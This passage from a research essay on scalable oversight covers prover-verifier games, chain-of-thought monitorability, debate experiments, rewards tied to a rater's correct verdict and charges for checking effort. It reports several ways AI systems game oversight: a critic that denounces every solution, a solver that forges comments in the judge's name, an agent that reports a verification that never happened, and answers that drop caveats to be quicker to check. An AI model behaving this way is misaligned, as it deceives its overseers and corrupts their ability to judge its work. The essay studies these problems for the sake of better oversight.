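The comparison with the ordinary game is also uncertain. Kim and Lee's reproduction lost almost 35 points against the solver, much more than the 20 points they attribute to the original. The reproduction used different models, a different training algorithm and different prompts, and it gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. They stopped it in round 4, when the sneaky prover failed to catch up with the helpful one. The helpful prover might have done better with other settings.

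The two systems also differed in how much they could write before the proof. The solver could write up to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) before the translator began, and the translator could then write as many again, whereas the ordinary prover had to start its proof immediately. Kim and Lee acknowledge this difference as the other possible cause of the tax. Researchers could test it by letting the ordinary prover reason privately first and applying the checkability reward only to the proof. If that closed the gap, a single model could solve first and explain afterwards.

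Even if the translator preserves accuracy, checkability still requires the system to write more text. When the translation is about as long as the solution, the system writes about twice as much, which is a tax of roughly 100% on Leike's measure. Users who only want the answer could skip the translation, which they can't do in the ordinary game.

### Explanations that do not match the reasoning

An explanation written afterwards may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Kim and Lee's use of "faithful" can hide this problem, because elsewhere in AI research a faithful explanation reflects the process that produced the answer. Their prompt asks the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward only checks that the final answer is the same. A solver could guess correctly, and the translator could earn a high reward for a sound proof that played no part in the guess.

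The standard reply is that people can check an answer without knowing how it was found. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability on these grounds. An explanation describes how the model reasoned, whether or not the reasoning is correct, while a legible solution lets someone verify the answer however the model reached it. Mathematicians also leave their false starts out of published proofs, and this doesn't make readers trust the proofs less.

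This reply is convincing when the text contains everything needed to settle the question, as a complete proof does, but weaker when the verifier can check only part of the argument. Suppose a model recommends a medicine because the user seemed to want it, and a translator then lists studies in its favour. Every study may be real, but the user would judge the list differently after learning that the model had chosen the medicine first. The reply also fails when the question is about the model's behaviour. For instance, a correct answer on a test doesn't show whether the model cheated.

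Researchers who want to catch such behaviour read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes before answering. The chain of thought can leave out steps as long as it includes the information a monitor needs, in a form the monitor can understand. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that skips writing down 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication. A monitor that knows this fact can still follow the working.

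### The monitorability tax

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether the model relied on a hint or exploited a flaw in a coding test. OpenAI built 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and final output, so a polished answer is a poor substitute for the chain of thought when checking how a model behaved.

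OpenAI also trained a series of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of a hundred, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it out.

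The smaller model needs more inference compute to match the larger one's capability, and OpenAI calls this extra compute a monitorability tax. It also uses the term for the slight loss of capability compared with spending the same compute on the larger model. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well. It measured capability on mathematics, science and coding, the same subjects used in training, and did not count the extra time users would have to wait.

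Both taxes can take the form of extra compute. The translator's extra text helps someone check an answer, while the small model's longer reasoning helps someone find out how the model behaved. OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions about their behaviour, such as whether they had made meaningful use of a hint. This made the models easier to monitor, but much of the benefit came from the chain of thought they produced in response to the follow-up question. The replies alone helped less, and OpenAI concludes that the models were not forthcoming in them. These results are preliminary, but they are a reason not to rely on a model's later account of its own conduct.

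Training may be able to reduce the monitorability tax. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports substantially restoring monitorability in test models that had lost it, including some whose reasoning had been compressed. The method encourages models to keep information about the output in their chains of thought. However, Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI tries to avoid strong optimization pressure on chains of thought, because monitoring depends on their staying informative and legible.

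### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics is the clearest case of an answer that people can trust without knowing how a model found it. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A proof written in Lean is a certificate, meaning evidence that can be confirmed mechanically. A sneaky prover can't sway the checker with persuasive writing, so barring bugs in the checker, this gives soundness without adversarial training. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in ordinary language, and the checker can't confirm a correct proof that has no Lean version.

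On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Many have Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that some without one could contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point, and specialists have to read the arguments for the rest.

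Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's smaller release in August had included complete formal proofs in Lean for all ten results. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI also published the model's reconstruction of how the proofs came together, but not the reasoning it was based on. Readers therefore can't tell whether the reconstruction is accurate. If it isn't, it may mislead them about how the model found the proofs, but the theorems are no less secure.

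A Lean proof can also be valid without helping anyone understand why the theorem is true. The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the October release want AI companies to provide formal proofs whenever possible. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that they also want funding for researchers to understand the results, and that they believe people still need to understand them even when machines produce the arguments.

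## Paying an assistant when the rater reaches the correct verdict

A program can confirm a Lean proof, but for most questions someone has to judge whether an answer is right. One proposal is to train an assistant to help this rater by giving arguments, critiques or evidence, and to reward it only if the rater's verdict matches the ground truth. The reward doesn't depend on whether the rater accepts the answer or likes the help. The assistant doesn't need to have written the answer. A critic gets the same reward for persuading the rater to reject another model's wrong answer as for persuading the rater to accept a right one.

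### The reward and its refinements

Call the question *x*, the assistant's help *h*, the rater's verdict *v*(*x*, *h*) and the correct verdict *y*. The simplest version is:

reward = 1 if *v*(*x*, *h*) = *y*, and 0 otherwise

Over many questions, the average reward equals the rater's accuracy. But a yes-or-no verdict can't express doubt. If an assistant thinks an answer is 60% likely to be right, it maximizes its expected reward by getting the rater to accept the answer, and it gains nothing by conveying its uncertainty.

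A refinement asks the rater for a probability and scores it with a proper scoring rule. By the definition in *Approaching Utopia* (2012), a rule is strictly proper if forecasters maximize their expected score only by reporting what they believe. One such rule takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the true outcome. If the rater gives the correct verdict a probability of *p*₀ before the help and *p*₁ after it, the assistant can be paid for the improvement:

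reward = ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₀

Help that raises the rater's probability for the correct verdict from 0.6 to 0.9 receives a reward of about 0.41, and help that lowers it from 0.6 to 0.2 receives a penalty of about 1.10. If the assistant could move the rater to any probability, its expected reward would be highest if it moved them to its own. This gives the assistant a reason to share its doubts.

*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) describes an adviser that similarly aims to add as much value as possible to a decision a person has already made. It estimates how likely the person is to accept a recommendation that contradicts that decision, and it can stay silent, which leaves the decision in place.

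Subtracting the unassisted score is useful for measuring help and deciding when to offer it, but it may not affect training. GRPO compares each piece of help with the others for the same question, so an unassisted score they all share cancels out. Only the choice of scoring rule then matters, unless raters with different starting beliefs judge different pieces.

Adding a bonus for approval can undermine the incentive to report truthfully. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) analyses an agent that earns one reward from a proper scoring rule for its probability report and another when the report wins approval. Unless the approval rule is a straight-line function of the report, telling the truth no longer maximises the agent's total reward. A developer who combines a verdict reward with a reward for user satisfaction could face a similar conflict.

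### When deferring beats checking

Suppose the assistant recommends the right verdict 90% of the time. A rater who always defers to it is also right 90% of the time. Another rater checks, and judges correctly 85% of the time when the assistant is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. This rater's accuracy is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 80% = 84.5%, so the assistant receives more reward on average from the rater who never checks.

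| Rater | Assistant right 90% of the time | Assistant right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 90% | 50% |
| Checks | 84.5% | 82.5% |

With these checking rates, deference earns more reward if the assistant is right more than about 84% of the time. The developer trains only the assistant, but the assistant's writing can influence whether the rater checks. Training could therefore favour a confident recommendation over help that prompts the rater to look for mistakes.

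Deferring to an assistant that is right 90% of the time can be sensible, but out of 100 recommendations, the deferring rater accepts all 10 wrong ones. The checking rater accepts only 2 of them but also rejects 13.5 right ones. Checking is better if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The checking rater also loses less accuracy on unfamiliar questions. If the assistant's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, the deferring rater's accuracy falls by 40 percentage points and the checking rater's by only two.

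*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) raises the same objection to scoring oversight methods by the judge's accuracy. Because current models are already quite truthful, such a score can favour having no oversight. The paper instead proposes the agent score difference, which compares a model's score when it argues for the true answer with its score when it argues for the false one. A judge who always defers to the model rewards both equally, so the difference is zero.

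*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses macro-F1 for a similar reason. This measure scores a judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers separately, then averages the two scores. In the example where the assistant is right 90% of the time, the deferring rater gets 0.47 and the checking rater gets 0.71, which reverses their order.

Another remedy is to have the assistant argue for the wrong side half the time, as in the right-hand column of the table. But an assistant rewarded for correct verdicts would do best by arguing badly when it has the wrong side. That side needs an advocate rewarded for incorrect verdicts, like the sneaky prover in Kirchner and colleagues' game.

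*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested a seemingly simpler alternative, paying the raters a bonus for accuracy, both with and without AI assistance. The bonus neither raised overall accuracy nor reduced over-reliance on the AI. It did raise unassisted raters' accuracy on the items the model had got wrong, to 67.1% from 61.4% without the bonus.

### Early experiments on debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. Two models argue opposing sides before a judge, and each earns its reward by winning. The first experiments with hard reading questions did not train any debaters and only tested whether arguments helped people judge.

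In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long text write convincing arguments for a right and a wrong answer. The arguments did not help people who hadn't read the whole text pick the right answer. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about equally well with or without the arguments.

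*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result. The judge had not read the 5,000 to 8,000-word story, but the debaters had and could show verified quotations from it, as Michael explains in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for the right or the wrong answer with equal probability, so a judge who guessed or always deferred to the expert would be right 50% of the time.

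Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancy with a person. With AI debaters and consultants from that period, judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy, and the difference was not significant. Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. If honest and dishonest consultants were equally common, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones. A judge with those rates would be right more often by always deferring to a consultant who was right more than about 83% of the time, so the deference problem doesn't depend on unusual numbers.

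When the text is hidden from the judge, debaters can also help simply by showing the judge evidence from it. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. Some of the earlier gain may therefore have come from debaters finding evidence rather than from better checking.

Their own experiments used programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over hearing only the proposer in three of five pairings of models, and made no detectable difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated its objections as claims to verify. In the two pairings without a gain, judges checked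 much less once they had a critic's opinion to summarize. Later rebuttals added almost nothing to the critic's first statement. These conditions plausibly explain the results, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

### Rewarding persuasion

Rewarding a debater for winning does not require ground truth, which is a large practical advantage. But this reward leads to accurate verdicts only if the truth is easier to defend to that particular judge than a falsehood.

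Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found some support for this. When judges could not see the passage, optimizing the debaters for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, went further and trained models to win. With debate, judges were right 82.5% of the time on easy questions and 65.7% on hard ones, compared with 73.5% and 56.7% with one consultant. With two consultants who did not answer each other, judges were right 82.2% and 62.0% of the time, so most of the benefit came from hearing both sides.

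In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues used RLHF to train critic models to point out problems in code. The reward again came from people's opinions of the critiques, not from whether the critiques led them to a correct verdict. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The models also invented bugs, but teams of a person and a critic model found about as many real bugs as the model alone, with fewer invented ones.

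More recently, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models were equally persuasive for true and false claims when people had little confidence in their own answer. False claims were less persuasive only to people who were already confident in the truth. Raters are most likely to need help when they lack that confidence.

An opposing argument can make up for some of this. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after an exchange. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not change significantly with a single consultant (51.3% to 48.8%). Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%,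 a change that was not statistically significant. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people also judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after debate than after consultancy. Consultancy made people who had started with mainstream views more confident even when they stayed wrong.

Those studies didn't train the debaters, and training can change which arguments a judge hears. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as judge. The proposer's solutions improved, but in the longer version of the debate the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to denounce every solution in harsh language, sometimes after first agreeing with it, and the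 judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic was rewarded for a rejection whether or not the solution was wrong. These results come from a single random seed.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found a way to limit this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to solve harder problems and to criticize the solutions, with a smaller Gemini model as a fixed judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments in the judge's name, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% before declining. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held steady, and the judge's verdicts remained informative for much longer. Training directly on the known answers gave a peak of 77.3%.

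This result required limiting critiques to 50–150 words, because in preliminary runs the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. The critic was also instructed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because its reward still came from making the solver lose.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

Kenton and colleagues also tested rewarding the critic when the judge reached the correct verdict. They kept the solver and judge fixed and trained only the critic, which no longer earned a reward for persuading the judge to reject a correct solution. The critic's reward rose slowly. When the researchers instead rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly itself, it learned to do so reasonably well, so difficulty identifying wrong solutions was not the main obstacle.

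They suggest the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy or too hard to change. A judge that keeps its first verdict whatever the critic writes provides no training signal. The task may have made this worse because the judge ruled only on the final answer. A critic could expose a bad step without showing that the answer was wrong, so the judge might still have to solve the problem.

Noise is also a problem in *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025), where an adviser's reward depends on whether another model succeeds with its advice. The same advice can work on one attempt and fail on the next. Averaging over several attempts makes the reward steadier but multiplies the number of model calls, which the researchers found too expensive. Averaging over several people's verdicts would cost far more.

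*JudgePanel* (2026) applies a verdict reward to a discussion among several simulated judges. The reward is largest when the discussion changes the judges' scores and ends in the correct verdict, and the penalty is largest when the discussion overturns a correct initial majority. This resembles rewarding an assistant for improving a rater's verdict, except that training also changes the judges, so there is no independent rater to help.

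The clearest success with people is in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Participants decided whether a short social media post came from a person or an AI. The assistant pointed out features to look for but could not state a verdict. With explanations from three leading models, 2,452 volunteers were right in only 51.3% of 21,263 decisions.

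The researchers used these decisions to train a simulator that predicts how people will respond to a given post and explanation. On new posts, it predicted individual decisions with 71.0% accuracy, compared with 60.8% for a version that saw only the post. If the simulator gives a probability *q* that a person will decide correctly, the assistant's reward is:

reward = max(1 + ln *q*, −5)

A 0.8 probability of the correct verdict gives a reward of about 0.78, 0.5 gives 0.31, and 0.1 gives −1.30. Because the reward is logarithmic, an explanation that misleads nearly everyone scores much lower than one that leaves people guessing. GRPO then compares eight explanations for each post, with small penalties for length and for drifting from the starting model.

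A new group of 693 people tested explanations from four versions of the same model, each trained with a different reward. The percentages are estimates adjusted for differences among participants and posts.

| Source of the reward | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A model's preference between explanations | 51.0% |
| Correctness of the assistant's own verdict | 54.6% |
| Simulator trained on a language model's decisions | 55.1% |
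| Simulator trained on people's decisions | 63.7% |

Correctness training produced a model that could classify 85.7% of test posts correctly, yet people who read its explanations did little better than chance. The language model that acted as a participant (third row) was right 76.4% of the time, far more often than the volunteers, so it was a poor guide to what would help them. We therefore can't assume that training with a model in place of the rater will help people, even though Kirchner and colleagues observed such transfer from a small verifier.

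It is less clear that people learned to check. Shu and colleagues banned explanations from stating a verdict, to prevent deference, but wording can still hint at one. "Look for neatly balanced contrasts" suggests an AI, while "look for informal language" suggests a person. In the original data, people were right about 65.3% of AI-written posts when the explanation used AI-related wording and 37.3% when it used human-related wording. The trained assistant may have learned to give better hints about its own verdict. Researchers could test this by giving people explanations that hint at the wrong verdict and measuring how often they resist. Shu and colleagues did not run that test. They also had no group without explanations, so they can't show how much the explanations helped compared with no help.

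If hinting at the verdict helps raters, stating it might help them more. A person who deferred to the classifier, which is 85.7% accurate, would be 22 points more accurate than one who used the best explanations. Rewarding the assistant for correct rater verdicts, without the ban on stating a verdict, would therefore probably produce an assistant that just announces its answer.

### Questions without known answers

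Rewarding an assistant for correct verdicts requires ground truth during training, but people need an assistant least on questions with known answers. The developer has to hope that the assistant learns a general way of helping, such as pointing to the decisive step or quoting the relevant passage, and keeps doing so when nobody knows the answer. Questions of value or taste may have no ground truth to train on.

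McAleese and colleagues trained critics on code, and those critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, even though most of those tasks did not involve code. This is somewhat encouraging because it shows that an ability to find faults can carry over to other kinds of tasks. But the training rewarded approval of the critiques, so the result doesn't show that a verdict reward teaches this ability.

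In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the gap between the reward on training problems and on new ones was smaller when the reward came from a model judge than when it came from known answers. They infer that learning to convince a judge generalizes more easily than learning mathematics, perhaps because a judge has the same weaknesses across questions while mathematical skills are more specific. An assistant trained on verdicts could likewise carry over its skill at persuading the rater more reliably than its knowledge of which verdict is correct. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether debate's benefits transfer to areas without verifiable answers.

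Developers can test for this before relying on it. They could train the assistant on mathematics, then measure raters' accuracy in a field where the assistant wasn't trained and where experts know the answers but the raters don't. The test would need plenty of questions that the assistant gets wrong, because otherwise raters who have learned to defer to it will look accurate.

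## Charging a model for the effort of checking it

A reward for the rater's correct verdict is the same whether the rater needed two minutes or ten. A developer who cares about the difference can subtract a charge for effort:

reward = *V* × (1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) − *c* × *t*

*V* is the value of a correct verdict, *t* is the effort spent checking, and *c* is the penalty per unit of effort. Checking can take considerable effort. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked data-driven articles with the help of several tools. They took 24.3 minutes on average to reach 6.0 verdicts, or about four minutes per verdict.

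### What the price decides

Suppose raters reach the correct verdict 90% of the time on each of two answers, but one takes 2 minutes to check and the other takes 10. If *V* is 1, the average rewards are 0.9 − 2*c* and 0.9 − 10*c*, so the answer that is quicker to check earns more whenever *c* is above zero.

Now suppose the slower answer includes a full derivation, and raters who work through it are right 98% of the time. Their accuracy is 0.08 higher than with the faster answer, but checking takes eight minutes longer, so the two answers score the same if the penalty is 0.01 per minute.

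| Price per minute | 2 minutes, 90% accuracy | 10 minutes, 98% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.005 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

At the tie, 100 minutes of a rater's time are worth as much as one correct verdict, or $50 if raters earn $30 an hour. A correct verdict on a drug dosage is probably worth more than that, and one on a restaurant's opening hours is worth much less, so a single price won't suit every task.

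The size of the penalty for checking time can also stop mattering in training. Suppose GRPO compares four answers that all led to correct verdicts, three after 2 minutes of checking and one after 3. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, even a tiny penalty gives the slower answer an advantage of about −1.73 and the others about +0.58. The extra minute then counts as much as a wrong verdict would in a group with three correct ones. Dr. GRPO avoids this problem by skipping the division.

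A simpler option is to fix the checking time and reward only accurate verdicts. Kirchner and colleagues gave their contractors 45 seconds per solution, and *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) allows three minutes for each mathematics question. Answers that take too long to check then lead to more wrong verdicts. But under a three-minute limit, an answer that takes one minute to check gets no more reward than one that takes nearly three, and an answer that needs four minutes may do as badly as one that needs an hour.

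### Ways to measure effort

The developer wants to penalize the model for the effort that a reliable check requires, but can only observe the effort that raters spend. Raters who skip the check therefore look as efficient as raters whose check was easy.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three science articles. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. Each person could consult the full article, three retrieved passages or a model's explanation, which usually defended the answer. The last column below is estimated from the other figures, assuming exactly 30% of the details were wrong.

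| Support | Seconds per detail | Accuracy | Details accepted | Wrong details caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Retrieved passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% |

With *V* at 1, the full article earns the highest reward when the charge is below about 0.12 per minute, the passages when it is between 0.12 and 0.18, and the explanation when it is above 0.18. A high charge therefore favours the explanation, even though people who saw it missed most of the errors. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but people who saw explanations were significantly worse at catching wrong details. The times cover only correct verdicts, whereas a charge would normally apply to wrong ones too.

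Highlighting has a similar effect. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged answers with or without highlights on the key facts. The highlights cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds and raised accuracy on right answers from 79% to 84%, but lowered it on wrong answers from 72% to 55%. People also don't reliably slow down when an explanation is wrong. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), they spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, and their accuracy on the former was 35%, compared with 49% in the baseline condition.

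One remedy is to set a minimum rate at which raters must catch wrong answers, and to reward quick checking only when raters exceed that rate. To measure the rate, the developer needs enough answers that are known to be wrong.

Counting the sources that raters open is less intrusive than timing the raters, but it can be badly misleading. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people with the full article could open it once and judge all five details from it, while the others had a separate panel for each detail. Checking the full article was slowest, but this count would make it look easiest. Opening a source also doesn't mean reading it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people can open the evidence if they wish and are then asked which sources they based their decision on. That is more informative, though it depends on people knowing and reporting what influenced them.

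A model verifier's compute is the easiest measure of checking effort to use in training, because the developer can record it for every answer without hiring anyone. But it may be much higher or lower than the effort a person would need. In the theorem-proving experiments in *RLVP* (2026), the system generated a proof step in milliseconds and then waited seconds for a program to verify it, a delay that adds no effort for a human reader. A proof that skips a hard step may take a language model very little compute to read but take a person an hour to understand.

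Using more compute for checking can also make the verdict more accurate. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) compared 17 ways of checking the work of coding agents, models that carry out programming tasks in many steps. Adding rounds of review or independent critics raised average accuracy on one benchmark by up to 3.5 percentage points. Whether that gain justifies the extra compute depends on how much the compute costs, as it does with people's time.

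### Programs that people can repair faster

An early attempt to optimize for both speed and success used programs that contained errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, had a model divide a faulty program into smaller functions, each with a described subtask, so that people could find and fix the errors. They scored each decomposition by its assistive value:

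assistive value = ∫₀ᵀ *q*(*t*) d*t*

Here *q*(*t*) is the share of test cases that the program passes after a person has worked on it for time *t*, and *T* is the time limit. Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests at first and the limit is 60 minutes. If someone fixes it completely after 20 minutes, the assistive value is 0.4 × 20 + 1 × 40 = 48. If the fix takes 50 minutes, the value is 30, and if no one fixes it, the value is 24. The formula needs no separate penalty for time, because each minute of delay already lowers the value by the share of tests that the fix would have added.

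The researchers collected repair times and comments from people who had worked with different decompositions. They put five pairs of better and worse decompositions in GPT-4's prompt as examples. GPT-4 then criticized a new decomposition, revised it and chose the version it expected to help most. The decomposed program had to produce the same outputs as the original on the test cases, so GPT-4 could not help by fixing the program itself.

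The study took 177 hours and involved 30 programmers, 11 of them experts. The test used 30 problems that the model had failed to solve.

| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Programs fully repaired, original version | 56.7% | 30.0% |
| Programs fully repaired, decomposed version | 90.0% | 63.3% |
| Increase in speed | 2.4 times | 3.3 times |

Non-experts with the decomposed programs did about as well as experts without them. Most of the benefit came on hard problems. The decompositions also helped model verifiers. On one set of problems, GPT-4's accuracy in judging its own programs rose from 10.2% to 42.9%.

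When people compared two decompositions without attempting a repair, they picked the one with the higher assistive value 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4, given examples, picked it 78.1% of the time. At least on this task, a developer would have learned almost nothing about effort by asking raters which version looked easier to work with.

The study does not show how well the objective works under stronger optimization. Wen and colleagues used examples in prompts and then trained a smaller model to imitate the results, but left reinforcement learning to future work. They also did not test programs with subtle errors designed to mislead. Wen and Zhong's later test of approval training used reinforcement learning but did not reward assistive value. Shu and colleagues came closer in 2026 by training an assistant on predicted human decisions, but their reward did not account for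 how long people needed.

### Finding the decisions that need a check

The effort of checking grows quickly when a model acts as an agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that agents produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than people can meaningfully review them. Users also have to approve individual actions while working on their own task, and after many requests they stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. The paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

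Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in training. If developers count a tired user's quick approval as success, agents may learn to write confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. They therefore treat a drop in review time with an unchanged approval rate as a possible sign that oversight is failing. Penalizing a model for review time would reward that pattern. The researchers suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers still catch them, but caution that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

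Another way to reduce the load is to direct users to the few decisions that most need their attention. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built AgentMonBench to test how well models can do this for software projects. A model acting as a monitor has to find the important decisions and cite the evidence for them. The benchmark has three datasets with 100 examples each:

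- SpecGAP removes 484 requirements from task documents but leaves the code that implements them. The monitor has to find the behaviour that the document no longer specifies.
- SilentSwap makes five changes to each program that contradict its documentation but still pass the existing tests. One example replaces exact matching with similarity of meaning in a scoring rule.
- FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor has to identify the decision the user should have been asked about.

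The researchers also developed the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, a program that groups related pieces of code or agent actions and links each group to its source. It uses no language model and needs no training. They compared monitors that read this graph with monitors that read the raw material. The table shows the results for Kimi K3, one of the stronger of the eight models tested. The scores measure how well it identified missing requirements in SpecGAP and located changed lines in SilentSwap, and how often it cited relevant evidence in FeedbackTrace. The false-alarm rates come from a separate test on 50 examples per dataset, none of which contained anything to report.

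| Dataset | Score, raw | Score, graph | False alarms, raw | False alarms, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.494 | 0.558 | 22% | 20% |
| SilentSwap | 0.555 | 0.681 | 38% | 22% |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.550 | 0.610 | 40% | 30% |

The graph helped most models on most measures, but false alarms remain a serious problem because each takes up a user's time. With the graph, Kimi K3 raised an alarm in 58% of the FeedbackTrace sessions that warranted one. If one session in ten warrants an alarm, 100 sessions would produce about 6 justified alarms and 27 false ones. GPT-5.6 Luna did far worse, with false alarms in 84% of ordinary sessions. Better retrieval may not be enough to fix this, because for the three models whose failures the researchers analysed, the monitor had the relevant evidence in view in every failed FeedbackTrace case and still misjudged it.

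Sun and colleagues also added the graph and a set of review instructions to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and ran it on five research tasks. In one, Codex without the review reported a gain of 3.33 percentage points from extra training data. With the review, it found that 8 of the 80 extra samples came from the validation data, reported this to the user and kept the original configuration. The review exposed the main problem in all five tasks, but each comparison used only one pair of runs. The study did not measure whether users checked faster or more accurately, so it is still a hypothesis that the review reduces their effort.

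### How a model could avoid the charge

A model can reduce the penalty for checking effort by leaving out caveats, even though this makes the rest of its answer no easier to check. If an assistant recommends ibuprofen for a headache, a warning about kidney disease gives the rater one more thing to verify. To remove the incentive to omit it, the developer can count an answer as wrong when it lacks an important caveat, and have someone look specifically for omissions. SpecGAP suggests that models can't yet find omissions reliably, even when they have code to compare with the document. A missing medical warning may be harder to find, because the rater may have nothing similar to compare the answer with.

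A model can also reduce the effort of checking its answer by making fewer claims. An answer with five claims may take half as long to check as one with ten, even if the user needed all ten. Penalizing the average checking time per claim would instead encourage the model to add trivial claims, which lower the average. It is better to specify what a complete answer must cover. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), on training models to write peer reviews and rebuttals, rewards complete sections and penalizes texts that are too short or too long.

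*Procedure without Judgment* (2026) offers a more precise version, in which a small model has to choose a sufficient set of items with none to spare. An early reward gave half its weight to recall and sufficiency and penalized only the model's probes, and the model padded its answers. The later reward also deducts 0.05 for each surplus item and gives half its weight to an exact answer. Leaving aside the penalty for probes, a set with three necessary items and two surplus ones would score about 0.74 under the early reward and 0.34 under the later one. The new penalty applies only to surplus items, so dropping a necessary one doesn't reduce it. Applying this penalty requires knowing which items are necessary, which is much harder for an open-ended question.

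Finally, a model can move the difficulty somewhere the developer isn't measuring. It might replace an explanation with a link to a 300-page report, or put the hard part of a program in a function that the rater never opens. In another of the Codex tasks, the agent reported that it had verified a connection to an outside service. Its report was quick to read, but the test had reused a stored response and never contacted the service. To catch this, the developer has to measure the effort of the whole check, including reading the linked sources, code and execution records, plus any time people later spend on repairs. Raters also need to treat a claim as unverified when they can't trace it to evidence, or the model will still gain by putting that evidence out of reach.

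## Paying for proofs, bluffs and "I don't know"

A model that declines to answer, which researchers call abstaining, avoids both the penalty for a wrong answer and the deduction for checking it. "I don't know" is useful when it is true, because the user can look elsewhere. But too small a reward for abstaining encourages guessing, and too large a reward teaches the model to abstain on questions it could have answered. Any reply that is rewarded without passing a check raises the same difficulty.

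### When a guess is worth the risk

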